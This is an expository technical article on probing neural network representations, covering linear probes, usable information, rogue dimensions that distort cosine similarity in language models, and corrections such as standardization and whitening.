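# Detecting capabilities that linear probes and fixed readouts fail to reveal in neural networks

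## What a probe measures and what it leaves open

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer takes in lists of numbers (vectors) and computes new ones. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, until the outputs suit some task. Nobody chooses what the vectors between layers should mean, and a person who prints one out sees hundreds or thousands of unlabeled decimals.

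A network's encoder is the part that turns an input into these internal vectors. Its output for one input at one layer is a representation, which may be a single vector or a set of them. A language model produces one vector per token (a word or a piece of a word), and an image model often produces one per region of the picture. Probing tests what a representation holds. The researcher freezes the encoder, leaving its weights unchanged throughout the test, and applies a readout, which is any rule that turns the vectors into an answer with a score. Some readouts need no fitting, such as measuring the angle between two vectors. The most common readout is a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression that the researcher trains on frozen representations to predict a chosen property.

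Researchers use these scores to compare encoders, to pick layers and to argue about what a model has learned. A low score is hard to interpret because the information may be missing from the representation, or it may be there in a form that this readout cannot extract, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

### The procedure and its origin

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the sixth layer of a language model distinguishes nouns from verbs. The test has four steps.

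1. Run a few thousand sentences through the frozen model and store the vector that the sixth layer produces for each word.
2. Attach to each vector the part-of-speech tag that human annotators gave the word.
3. Fit a classifier on some of these pairs. A linear probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is the stored vector, W a matrix and b a list of offsets; the softmax function turns the results into probabilities over the tags. Training changes W and b and nothing else.
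4. Score the classifier on pairs held back from the fitting, and set the result beside a baseline, such as always guessing the commonest tag or probing a copy of the network with random weights.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of probing, formalizes the method and points out that a probe's score depends on the probe and the probing data as well as on the network and its training data. A score of 87.8, for example, can't be judged high or low without a comparison.

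Belinkov traces probing to two 2015 papers, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. In 2016, Shi, Padhi and Knight did the same with the hidden states of a translation system, to find out whether it had learned any syntax without having it built in. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, independently proposed the method for image networks and called the classifiers "probes". They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, and they blocked the probes' training signal from flowing back so that measuring the network could not change it.

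Their best-known result comes from ResNet-50, an image classifier that sorts pictures into 1,000 classes. A linear probe on the raw pixels got 99% of validation images wrong. The error fell to 94% after the first block of layers, about 77% halfway through the network, and 31% at the last block, with almost no increases along the way. Training had directly pushed only the final layer to make the classes linearly separable.

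Alain and Bengio discarded some of the information in the layers of the paper's two large networks, Inception v3 and ResNet-50, before training the probes. Early layers of Inception v3 hold a few million numbers per image, and a single probe on all of them would take up gigabytes. To reduce the size, Alain and Bengio kept 1,000 randomly chosen numbers per layer. In ResNet-50, they instead pooled each channel over the whole image.

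### Why the probe is usually linear

Linear probes are used partly for practical reasons. Fitting a linear softmax classifier is a convex problem, so the fitting can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, and a low score isn't the result of an unlucky start. A linear probe also resembles the network's own last step, since most classifiers and language models end in a linear map. And a weak probe is less able to compute the answer itself. Hupkes and colleagues, quoted by Belinkov, describe the risk that a more complex probe "infers features that are not actually used by the network".

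In the February 2026 preprint *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har add an architectural reason: transformers, the design used in nearly all current language models, pass information through linear maps, both in the attention mechanism and at the output. Any feature that such a map picks up must lie in directions that stay the same across contexts, and these are the features a linear probe can detect. Their experiment also shows a limit of this argument. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced the linear output layer with a small nonlinear network. That output reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same vectors reached about 20%. The linear probe did succeed in the training runs where the network happened to arrange the numbers in a circle. This is one tiny model on one arithmetic task, but it shows that a linear probe can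 miss information the network has. Linear probes can also fail when features overlap in shared directions (superposition) or lie along curves.

### Four claims behind one score

People might draw at least four conclusions about a network from a good probe score for some property: that the information is present in the representation, that a given readout can decode it, that the network uses it, and that the network shows it in its output. Some of these can be true while others are false, and this happens more easily than the phrase "the model has learned X" suggests.

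Presence is the weakest claim about what a representation contains. In information theory, a property Y is present in a representation R if their mutual information I(R;Y) is above zero, so an observer with unlimited computing power could guess Y better with R than without it. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that this definition makes the question of presence nearly trivial for language. If every sentence has a different representation, the representation contains exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself.

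They assumed that condition. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) later proved a version of it for decoder-only transformers, which generate text from left to right. Every component of the network is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so the squared distance between the final vectors of two different prompts is a real-analytic function of the network's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The paper rules out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. Random starting weights therefore give the prompts different vectors with probability one. Gradient descent cannot squeeze a region with volume into a set without any, so the result still holds after training. Billions of comparisons on six language models found no two prompts with the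 same vector, and the paper's algorithm recovered exact prompts from the vectors of a single layer by testing candidate tokens position by position.

The proof works with real numbers, while actual models store weights and vectors at finite precision, a caveat that *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) repeats when it builds on the theorem. Coarse rounding or non-smooth components can produce collisions. The theorem also doesn't cover image encoders, and Alain and Bengio mention reconstruction experiments in which much of a picture's detail was lost by the last layers. For text, though, the information is almost guaranteed to be present, in the same sense that the string "17 × 23" contains the number 391, so its presence distinguishes nothing. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes recovering a prompt as a problem with a single correct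 answer that is difficult to compute.

A probe measures decodability, which is whether a stated class of readouts can recover a property from the representation, given a stated amount of training data. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue that a claim of linear decodability is well defined only for a named model, layer, feature and dataset. They cite GloVe, a set of word vectors that solved 75% of the analogies ("a is to b as c is to what?") in one test and under 30% in a larger one.

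A probe alone cannot establish that a network uses the information the probe finds. Use is causal, and the probe's result never enters the network's computation, so only an intervention can establish it. Belinkov reviews the evidence. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task, yet probes could still recover it. Elazar and colleagues removed properties from a language model's vectors by fitting linear probes and deleting the directions those probes relied on. A high probe score did not reliably predict a large drop in language modelling performance. Probes do sometimes find information the network uses: when Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a model's vectors, the model got better at subject-verb agreement.

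Expression means that the network gives the right answer itself in its output, not just information about the prompt. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* sketches an extension of the injectivity proof from hidden vectors to the full list of next-token probabilities. If that extension holds, the output too contains everything about the prompt in the information-theoretic sense.

Presence alone is too weak a standard for a capability, because every network that preserved its input would then have every ability. Decodability can be enough for a component, such as an image encoder built for others to attach a readout to, but the capability then belongs to the encoder together with that readout and the data used to fit it. A complete model that answers by itself should meet a stricter condition: its own later layers can turn the information into correct behaviour, under some prompt or after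 some reasonable elicitation (the prompting, tools or training that get a model to show what it can do). A correct answer under one prompt is enough to demonstrate the capability, but a wrong answer does not rule it out. *Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources* (Wu, 2026), a single-author preprint on memory in learning systems, takes a similar position. It defines the content of an internal state by the answers that the system's installed operations return, which excludes any decoder that only an outside analyst has. On that definition, a property that a probe can decode but the network never uses could contribute to a capability but is not one by itself.

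### Information that a given readout can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supplied the mathematics for decodability. Choose a class V of readouts, for example all linear probes. Each readout f in the class takes a representation x and returns a probability for every possible label. Its log loss on an example is −log f[x](y), where y is the true label; with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and a readout that gives the true label a probability of one half loses one bit. Then

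H_V(Y|X) = the lowest expected log loss that any readout in V achieves when it receives X,

H_V(Y|∅) = the lowest expected log loss that any readout in V achieves when it receives nothing,

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

The last quantity, the predictive V-information I_V from X to Y, measures in bits how much the representation X helps readouts in the class V predict Y. V must include readouts that ignore their input, which guarantees that I_V is never negative. If V contains every possible function, I_V equals ordinary mutual information.

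Two fair coin tosses, recorded as a and b, each 0 or 1, illustrate the difference. The property to predict is a. If the representation is the pair (a, b), a linear probe can predict a with a loss arbitrarily close to zero. Without the representation the loss is one bit, so the V-information is one bit. Now suppose the representation is (a XOR b, b) instead, where XOR gives 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they agree. This recoding preserves all the information, since applying XOR to the two new entries returns a. But no straight line separates the cases with a = 0 from those with a = 1, so the best linear probe assigns probability one half every time, and the V-information drops to zero. Readouts that can also multiply the two entries together recover the full bit. Wu uses the same recoding as an example of a change that preserves information but alters how hard it is to read. *Bridging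 Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear code can have high total information and low usable information.

V-information resolves an apparent contradiction in the ResNet-50 results. If a later layer R₂ is computed entirely from an earlier layer R₁, the data processing inequality requires I(R₂;Y) ≤ I(R₁;Y), so computation cannot add information about the class Y. The last block of ResNet-50 therefore cannot contain more information about a picture's class than the pixels do, yet the probe's error fell from 99% to 31%. Alain and Bengio noticed this and concluded that networks produce computationally useful representations and that Shannon information is beside the point. V-information makes that conclusion exact because it does not obey the inequality, so a deeper layer can have more usable information than the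 layer it was computed from. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text. A reader without the key gets almost nothing from it, and decryption raises the usable information from near zero.

Even untrained layers can make an input easier for a linear probe to classify. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that random, untrained layers reduced the probe's test error from 8% to 2%. The baselines should therefore include a probe on a randomly initialised network.

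The inequality holds for a layer's whole set of vectors but not for a single token's vector, because attention brings in information from other tokens. The first layer's vector for "love" identifies only the word, while a later one can also reflect whether the sentence makes it a noun or a verb. Probes usually work on single tokens, so their scores can rise because information arrived from other tokens or because existing information became easier to read. A falling score can also mislead. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) examined ELMo, an older language model with two contextual layers above its word vectors. Measured as a gain over the word vectors alone, usable part-of-speech information fell from 0.20 bits in the first contextual layer to 0.16 in the second. When the probe received the word vector alongside the layer's vector, so that the layer had to add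 only what the word vector lacked, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. Half of the apparent loss therefore came from the second layer's weaker record of the word's identity, and the information from context had fallen much less. In RoBERTa, a twelve-layer model, part-of-speech information from context also stayed readable into deeper layers than the plain comparison had suggested.

### Larger classes of readouts and finite data

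If a researcher replaces the linear probe with a larger class U that contains every linear readout, the best readout in U is at least as good as the best linear one, since the linear one is still available. Xu and colleagues state this as H_U(Y|X) ≤ H_V(Y|X) whenever U contains V. Their result concerns the loss and not the V-information I_V, because a larger class might also predict better without any input. For ordinary classifiers, both classes can already output any fixed set of label probabilities, so H_V(Y|∅) and H_U(Y|∅) are equal and moving to the larger class cannot lower the V-information.

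All this concerns the best readout in the class, which nobody has. The researcher has a finite sample and the readout that fits it. Xu and colleagues bound the error of estimating I_V from N examples by

4·R_N + 2B·√(2 log(1/δ) / N),

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. B limits how large the log loss can get, and R_N, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the class can fit pure noise on N examples. Both terms typically shrink with the square root of N, so halving the bound takes four times the data. A richer class has a larger R_N. It can fit accidents of the sample and then do worse on held-out data than a plain linear probe, although its best member is at least as good.

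Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, whose vectors reflect the whole sentence, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, as sources of part-of-speech information in eleven languages. In theory, BERT's vectors contain at least as much of this information, because a word's BERT vector determines the word and hence its fastText vector. But even using the best of 50 nonlinear probes for each estimate, they measured less information in BERT than in fastText in six languages, with a gap of 0.13 bits in Turkish. They attributed this to the finite training sets. That must explain why BERT scored lower at all, but the size of the set is not the only factor, since BERT scored higher in Marathi, which had the smallest set (about 3,000 tokens).

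A probe's loss is at least as high as the true uncertainty that remains given the representation, so its score gives a lower bound on the information in the representation, apart from sampling error in the test set. A high score on held-out data therefore shows that the information can be decoded, but a low score doesn't show how much more the representation might contain.

Pimentel and colleagues concluded that one should always use the best-performing probe, however complex. Hewitt and colleagues object that mutual information was never the right target, because a code that gave each sentence an arbitrary serial number would have as much of it as BERT does but would be impractical to use. They treat the class V as a hypothesis about the form in which the network stores a property, so a researcher who enlarges V is testing a different hypothesis. The two positions are closer than they appear,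 since Pimentel and colleagues also call for a rigorous measure of how easily one can extract a property. The strongest probe that the data will support is best for testing whether information has been destroyed, while a linear probe is better for testing whether a simple downstream component could use it. A strong probe may have learned the task from its training labels, and researchers check for this with control tasks, in which the labels are arbitrary.

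### Two senses of "deeper"

The claim that deeper representations are better can refer to later layers of one network or to networks with more layers. The ResNet-50 figures compare layers of one network, so they do not show that a 100-layer network would have more readable vectors than a 50-layer one, or that layer 20 of one corresponds to layer 20 of the other. The data processing inequality also applies only within a single network, where later layers are computed from earlier ones. Two separately trained networks can lose different information, and they usually differ in width and training data too.

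Lee and colleagues report that linear structure in language models is often clearest in the middle layers and weakens in later ones. They list the reason for this among the field's open problems.

An experiment by Alain and Bengio shows that a network can train without using all its layers. They built a classifier for handwritten digits with 128 fully connected layers, which they expected to fail in training under normal circumstances. They then added a shortcut that carried the input past the first half. The network now trained, but probes on each layer revealed that no useful signal was passing through the first 64, which the falling loss alone would not have shown. The shortcut also breaks the chain of layers that the data processing inequality requires, because the second half receives the input directly and can contain information that the last layers of the first half have lost.

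## Cosine similarity and the later layers of text encoders

Some of the evidence that text encoders get worse towards their last layers came from cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors and needs no fitting to the task. In 2020, Bommasani and colleagues compared vectors from four language models (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet) with human ratings of how similar two words are in meaning. In the final layers, the models' similarities had little or no relation to the ratings. Later work found that these layers still contained the meaning, but a few very large coordinates had dominated the similarity scores. The weak relation was therefore not evidence that the layers had lost general word meaning in favour of whatever the training task required.

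For two vectors u and v with d coordinates each, cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = u₁v₁/(‖u‖‖v‖) + u₂v₂/(‖u‖‖v‖) + … + u_d v_d/(‖u‖‖v‖),

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. It needs no labels and takes almost no time to compute, so search engines use it to rank documents and CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, uses it to match the two. The formula gives every coordinate the same weight, which means that the coordinates with the largest numbers count most.

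### How one coordinate can dominate

Ethayarajh (2019) defines the anisotropy of a layer as the expected cosine similarity of two tokens drawn at random from a corpus. Two random words are usually unrelated, so a good measure of similarity in meaning should give most such pairs a score near zero. But Ethayarajh found that in the last layer of GPT-2, almost any two words have a cosine similarity close to 1.

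A short calculation shows how a single coordinate can cause this. Draw two tokens independently, and let coordinate i have mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ over the corpus. The product uᵢvᵢ, which is the coordinate's term before division by the lengths, has

mean = μᵢ²,

variance = (μᵢ² + σᵢ²)² − μᵢ⁴ = σᵢ⁴ + 2μᵢ²σᵢ².

A coordinate's mean determines how much it adds to anisotropy, while its variance determines how much it affects which pairs rank as more similar. A coordinate with a large mean that hardly varies adds nearly the same amount to every pair, which moves all cosines towards 1 but mostly preserves their order. A coordinate with a mean of zero and a large standard deviation adds nothing to the anisotropy but can still determine the order. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) call coordinates with a mean far from zero and a very high variance "rogue dimensions".

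Suppose an encoder produces ten coordinates. One is rogue, with a corpus mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 4. The other nine carry meaning and have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. By the formulas above, the rogue coordinate's product has mean 36 and variance 1,408, while each meaning coordinate's product has mean 0 and variance 1. If the coordinates vary independently, the rogue one accounts for more than 99% of the sum's variance.

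Now take three words:

- a = (10; nine +1s)
- b = (2; nine +1s)
- c = (10; nine −1s)

Words a and b agree on all nine meaning coordinates, and a and c disagree on all nine. The raw cosine is (20 + 9)/(√109 · √13) = 0.77 for a and b and (100 − 9)/109 = 0.83 for a and c, so the opposites have the higher similarity. Standardization corrects this by subtracting each coordinate's corpus mean and dividing by its standard deviation, zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ. This turns the rogue entries 10, 2 and 10 into 1, −1 and 1 and leaves the other coordinates unchanged. The cosines become 0.8 for a and b and −0.8 for a and c.

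| Measure | a and b | a and c | Closer pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, raw vectors | 0.77 | 0.83 | a and c |
| Cosine, mean subtracted | −0.28 | 0.28 | a and c |
| Cosine, standardized | 0.80 | −0.80 | a and b |
| Euclidean distance, raw | 8 | 6 | a and c |
| Manhattan distance, raw | 8 | 18 | a and b |

Subtracting the mean is not enough here, because the rogue coordinate still varies four times as much as the others. Euclidean distance also fails, because squaring the differences amplifies the effect of that larger variation. Manhattan distance sums the absolute differences instead and gives the correct order.

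A linear probe doesn't need the correction, because for any probe that computes w·z + k on standardized vectors, a probe with weights wᵢ/σᵢ and a shifted offset computes the same thing on the raw ones. Standardizing can make the fitting easier, but it doesn't change the set of available linear probes or the usable information that Xu and colleagues' measure assigns to that set. In the example, a probe that ignores the rogue coordinate and adds up the other nine separates a and b from c without any preprocessing, so the failure is entirely in the fixed readout.

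### Rogue dimensions in four language models

Timkey and van Schijndel tested twelve-layer versions of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, whose vectors have 768 coordinates. They passed 85,000 tokens from English Wikipedia through each model and drew 500,000 random pairs from the resulting vectors. They then split the average cosine similarity of these pairs into the contributions of individual coordinates.

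They also deleted the coordinates with the largest contributions and recomputed every cosine. The squared correlation r² between the old and new values is the share of the variation in the original cosines that the remaining coordinates account for. If cosine reflected the whole vector, deleting one coordinate out of 768 would leave r² close to 1.

| Model and layer | Anisotropy | Share from the largest coordinate | r² after deleting one | r² after deleting three |
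|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97% | 0.028 | 0.024 |

In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, one coordinate contributed at least 99% of the expected cosine similarity. In its last layer, a single coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. In layer 11 of BERT, all but one of the 768 coordinates together accounted for less than 5% of the variation in cosine similarity. Single coordinates had much less influence in the models' first layers. For the fixed word vectors of GloVe and Word2Vec, the r² between cosine similarities before and after deleting one coordinate stayed above 0.98. Comparing cosine similarities between early and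 late layers, or between GloVe and BERT, therefore means comparing a measurement over hundreds of coordinates with one over a handful.

A few coordinates also dominated Euclidean distance in some layers, though not always the same layers as for cosine similarity. In layer 9 of GPT-2, the r² between the original distances and those computed without the three most variable coordinates was 0.002. In BERT's last layer, it was 0.99 after deleting one coordinate.

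The rogue dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the first tokens of two inputs had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, whatever the words were. Other pairs of tokens averaged 0.62.

Cosine similarity can depend heavily on these coordinates even when the model's predictions do not. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by setting one coordinate at a time to zero and measuring how much the predicted word probabilities changed (the KL divergence between the old and new distributions). In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated cosine hardly changed the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT, and rogue dimensions often mattered more than ordinary ones. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026), a preprint on the choice of similarity measure, cites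 work from 2021 in which deleting outlier dimensions damaged BERT. Standardization avoids that risk because it changes only the copy of the vectors that the researcher compares.

The last experiment returned to the human ratings. It used four standard collections of rated word pairs, with 4,577 pairs in all, and represented each word by its average vector over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences. Timkey and van Schijndel plotted the correlation between cosine and the ratings for every layer, with and without four kinds of postprocessing:

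- **Standardization** worked best and raised the correlation in every layer except the early layers of BERT.
- **Subtracting the mean** helped in most places but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also have exceptionally high variance. This is the failure in the second row of the worked example.
- **All-but-the-top**, a method from Mu and Viswanath (2018), subtracts the mean and deletes the few directions along which the vectors vary most. It was generally effective, but with seven directions deleted it left the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 correlating poorly.
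- **Ranking** replaces each entry by its rank within the vector, so that no entry can be far larger than the rest. This helped in every layer, though often less than standardization.

After standardization, the later layers matched the human ratings as well as the middle layers did, and sometimes better. The decline that Bommasani and colleagues observed was therefore mostly a readout gap. The result covers one property, word meaning averaged over many contexts, and four models of one size, so it doesn't show that every property is preserved through the last layer. Timkey and van Schijndel cite a 2019 study in which BERT's middle layers did better than its final ones on language understanding tasks.

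### Untuned BERT against GloVe

A comparison in *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) shows how much the readout can change the ranking of two encoders. Reimers and Gurevych wanted sentence vectors that could be compared quickly. Running BERT on every pair from a collection of 10,000 sentences takes about 50 million runs and 65 hours, while computing one vector per sentence and comparing the vectors by cosine similarity takes about five seconds.

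People were already doing this with untuned BERT, by averaging its output vectors or taking the vector of a special first token called CLS. Reimers and Gurevych tested both methods on seven collections of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity of meaning. The score was the Spearman correlation between cosine and the ratings, which compares only the order of the pairs. They separately trained a logistic regression classifier, a kind of linear probe, on the same sentence vectors for seven tasks, such as classifying film reviews by sentiment.

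| Sentence vector | Cosine: average correlation (× 100) | Trained classifier: average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged GloVe vectors | 61.3 | 81.5 |
| Averaged BERT vectors | 54.8 | 84.9 |
| BERT's CLS vector | 29.2 | 84.7 |
| Sentence-BERT (fine-tuned, base size) | 74.9 | 87.4 |

Under cosine similarity, averaged BERT embeddings score lower than averaged GloVe vectors, which ignore word order, and BERT's CLS vector scores less than half as much as GloVe. With a trained classifier, both BERT versions beat GloVe, and the 26-point gap between them shrinks to 0.3. Reimers and Gurevych attribute the reversal to the readout, because cosine similarity treats all dimensions equally while logistic regression can weight some more heavily than others.

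Their explanation fits the later work on rogue dimensions, but the two columns differ in task as well as readout, and a sentence vector can be good for detecting sentiment and bad for judging similarity. One result suggests that the task matters. MRPC, a paraphrase test, is the only classification task that compares two sentences, and it is also the only one on which GloVe beat the averaged BERT vectors (72.9% to 69.5%), even though the classifier could reweight the coordinates. A cleaner experiment would apply both readouts to the same sentence pairs, or standardize the BERT vectors and repeat the cosine test.

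Reimers and Gurevych also tried Euclidean and Manhattan distance on the similarity tasks, and the results were roughly the same as with cosine similarity. Manhattan distance solves the worked example, but it did little to improve untuned BERT's results.

### Changing the readout or retraining the encoder

Standardization treats each coordinate separately, so it cannot help when the dominant direction runs diagonally across many coordinates. Whitening handles that case. It estimates the covariance matrix Σ, which records how every pair of coordinates varies together, and transforms each vector as

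z = Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ).

The whitened coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance in every direction. If the original coordinates are uncorrelated, Σ is diagonal and whitening reduces to standardization. For 768 coordinates, standardization requires estimating 768 means and 768 standard deviations, while whitening requires estimating the means and 295,296 separate entries of Σ. Whitening also magnifies the directions with the least variance, which may hold mostly noise.

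Contrastive fine-tuning changes the encoder instead. Training pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes the vectors of mismatched texts apart, so the encoder learns to put meaning where the similarity measure can pick it up. One of the objectives in Sentence-BERT works this way. It takes an anchor sentence a, a related sentence p and an unrelated sentence n, and minimizes

max(‖s_a − s_p‖ − ‖s_a − s_n‖ + 1, 0),

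where s is a sentence's vector. The loss falls to zero once the related sentence is closer to the anchor than the unrelated one by a margin of at least 1. The model in the table above had a different objective. Reimers and Gurevych trained a classifier on about a million sentence pairs to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They let the training signal flow back into BERT and then discarded the classifier. This took less than 20 minutes and raised the average correlation under cosine from 54.8 to 74.9.

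The two kinds of repair support different conclusions about the original encoder. Standardization is reversible and leaves the weights alone, so any improvement must come from information already in the vectors. The same is true of full whitening if Σ is invertible. Fine-tuning produces a new encoder, so some of its improvement may come from what it learned from the million labeled pairs. Scores rose 20 points under cosine but only 2.5 under trained classifiers, which suggests that much of the training rearranged information BERT already held. This evidence is only suggestive because the two columns measure different tasks in different units.

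Both repairs require someone who has stored millions of vectors to recompute all of them. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026), a preprint that mentions this problem, proposes keeping the vectors and calibrating the cosine values against human similarity ratings, since a threshold such as 0.8 can mean different things in different models. This can make the values easier to interpret. But the calibration is monotone, so a higher cosine never gets a lower calibrated score, and it can't correct a wrong order such as that of 0.77 and 0.83 in the worked example.

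### Embedding models of 2025 and 2026

Developers now train embedding models for comparison by cosine, and the old problem has largely disappeared on ordinary similarity tests. In the single-author preprint *When Does Complexity Conditioning Help a Frozen Sentence Embedding?*, Hwang (2026) tested Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a small open model. The cosine similarity of its embeddings correlated with human ratings at 0.911 on 1,000 pairs from the STS Benchmark and at 0.873 on a larger sample. In 2019, averaged BERT vectors had scored 0.46 on that benchmark's test set.

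Hwang then measured how much a trained readout could add. The encoder stayed frozen, and a small network received the differences and products of the two processed sentence vectors. The network could adjust the cosine by at most 0.25. Its second output estimated how difficult the pair was, and this estimate was used to scale the adjustment. The readout raised the correlation by 0.022 on the STS Benchmark and by 0.037 on a set of question pairs from Quora. Without the difficulty estimate, the gain on the STS Benchmark was still 0.018, so some of the improvement came from having a trained readout for pairs.

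The same encoder did badly on PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning, such as "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". Cosine reached a correlation of only 0.338, which is low even though PAWS labels are yes or no and so limit a perfect ordering to about 0.87. Hwang's small network improved the correlation by 0.01 to 0.02 at best, and loosening the limit on the adjustment did not help further. Perhaps the sentence vectors have lost who chased whom, or perhaps a few thousand training pairs were too few for this readout to find it. The experiment doesn't show which, but unlike the experiments on BERT, it gives no sign of a large ability that cosine misses.

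Rogue dimensions still occur. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* compares similarity measures on nineteen text encoders. On the encoders whose vectors crowd together, cosine was beaten by measures based on ranks or absolute differences, which a few coordinates cannot dominate. The preprint's experiments removed the rogue dimensions and showed that they had caused the gap between the measures. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) reports coordinates with disproportionately high means in speech encoders as well.

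Vectors from general language models not tuned for similarity are riskier to use. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports that the average cosine between random words in Meta's Llama models jumps at the second layer and then falls, so the distortion does not always build up towards the last layer. For similarity tests without labels, the preprint recommends models with contrastive training and bidirectional attention, which lets each word's vector reflect the words both before and after it.

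The evidence from BERT does not necessarily apply to a current embedding model. A low cosine score from a raw language model is little evidence of a real weakness until someone has checked for dominant coordinates, which takes only a few thousand vectors and the sum at the start of this section. A low score is stronger evidence, though not proof, if the developers trained the model to work with cosine.

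### Objections to standardizing by default

Standardization uses no labels, but its means and standard deviations are estimated from a chosen corpus. Suppose the corpus in the worked example had contained few of the tokens that make the rogue coordinate vary, so that its estimated mean was 10 and its standard deviation 1. The entry for b would then become −8, and the cosine of a and b would fall from 0.8 to 0.35. Standardization also gives a coordinate that barely varies as much weight as any other, whether it carries a faint signal or noise. A comparison of two encoders should also apply the same correction to both. Mu and Viswanath developed all-but-the-top for fixed word vectors, so it might raise GloVe's scores too.

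Another objection concerns what cosine ignores. It discards the length of a vector, and if networks stored information in the length, cosine would miss it. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, a workshop paper, argue that many modern language models hardly use this information. Before each processing step, such a model applies RMSNorm, which divides the vector x by its length and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain:

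RMSNorm(x) = √d · (x/‖x‖) ⊙ g,

where g holds the gains and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Two vectors that differ only in length look almost identical to the step that follows.

Naihin and Stambler tested this on the language model Qwen3-8B. They swapped either the directions or the lengths of vectors between random tokens and measured the change in the model's predictions. Swapping directions had between 87 and 2,560 times as much effect as swapping lengths, depending on the layer. In a gentler comparison, they replaced directions at random and rescaled lengths by a factor of 0.5 to 5. Changing direction then had 2.2 times as much effect as changing length at layer 9, and 11.6 times as much at layer 27.

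Naihin and Stambler also compared cosine with the inner product as a feature detector. The inner product is the cosine multiplied by both vectors' lengths, so it responds to length as well as direction. The features were directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each internal vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. For each feature, they removed its component from the model's vectors and recorded how much the predictions changed. Cosine correlated more strongly with this change than the inner product did for about 44% of features at layer 9, 65% at layer 18 and 78% at layer 27. So cosine, the fixed readout that performed so badly in BERT's late layers, gets better with depth here.

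Part of this trend comes from pooling tokens with very different lengths. When Naihin and Stambler compared only tokens of similar length, cosine did better for 40% to 70% of features. The advantage also disappeared in the deep layers of three models that use LayerNorm, an older normalization that also subtracts the mean. They call the reason an open question.

These findings are compatible with those of Timkey and van Schijndel. Naihin and Stambler compared cosine with the inner product, and neither measure corrects for a coordinate that dominates a vector's direction. One coordinate can largely determine that direction even if the vector's length is irrelevant to the model. Naihin and Stambler suggest, but have not tested, a version of their score that multiplies the vector by the gains g before taking the cosine. This would weight coordinates by how strongly the network uses them, whereas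 standardization weights them by how much they vary in a corpus.

### Cosine between label vectors

Researchers sometimes also apply cosine similarity to the vectors in a model's output layer. A softmax classifier stores one vector g(y) for each label y, and a language model stores one for each token it can produce. For an input with final representation f, the score of label y before the softmax is f·g(y). Nielsen (2026), in the preprint *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations*, proves that the cosine between two label vectors carries no information about the probabilities, so two labels with similar vectors need not tend to receive high probability on the same inputs.

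The argument takes a few lines. Add the same vector t to every label vector. Every score then rises by the same amount f·t, and softmax ignores amounts that all labels share, so no probability changes for any input. The cosines do change. Take two different label vectors g₁ and g₂:

- With t = −(g₁ + g₂)/2, they become (g₁ − g₂)/2 and its exact opposite, and their cosine is −1.
- With t = g₁ − 2g₂, they become 2(g₁ − g₂) and g₁ − g₂, and their cosine is 1.

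Both altered models behave exactly like the original on every input.

Centering removes this freedom by requiring the label vectors to average to zero. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) adopts this convention because every softmax model has a centered equivalent. Nielsen shows that neither centering the vectors nor fixing their length makes cosine similarity a guide to the probabilities.

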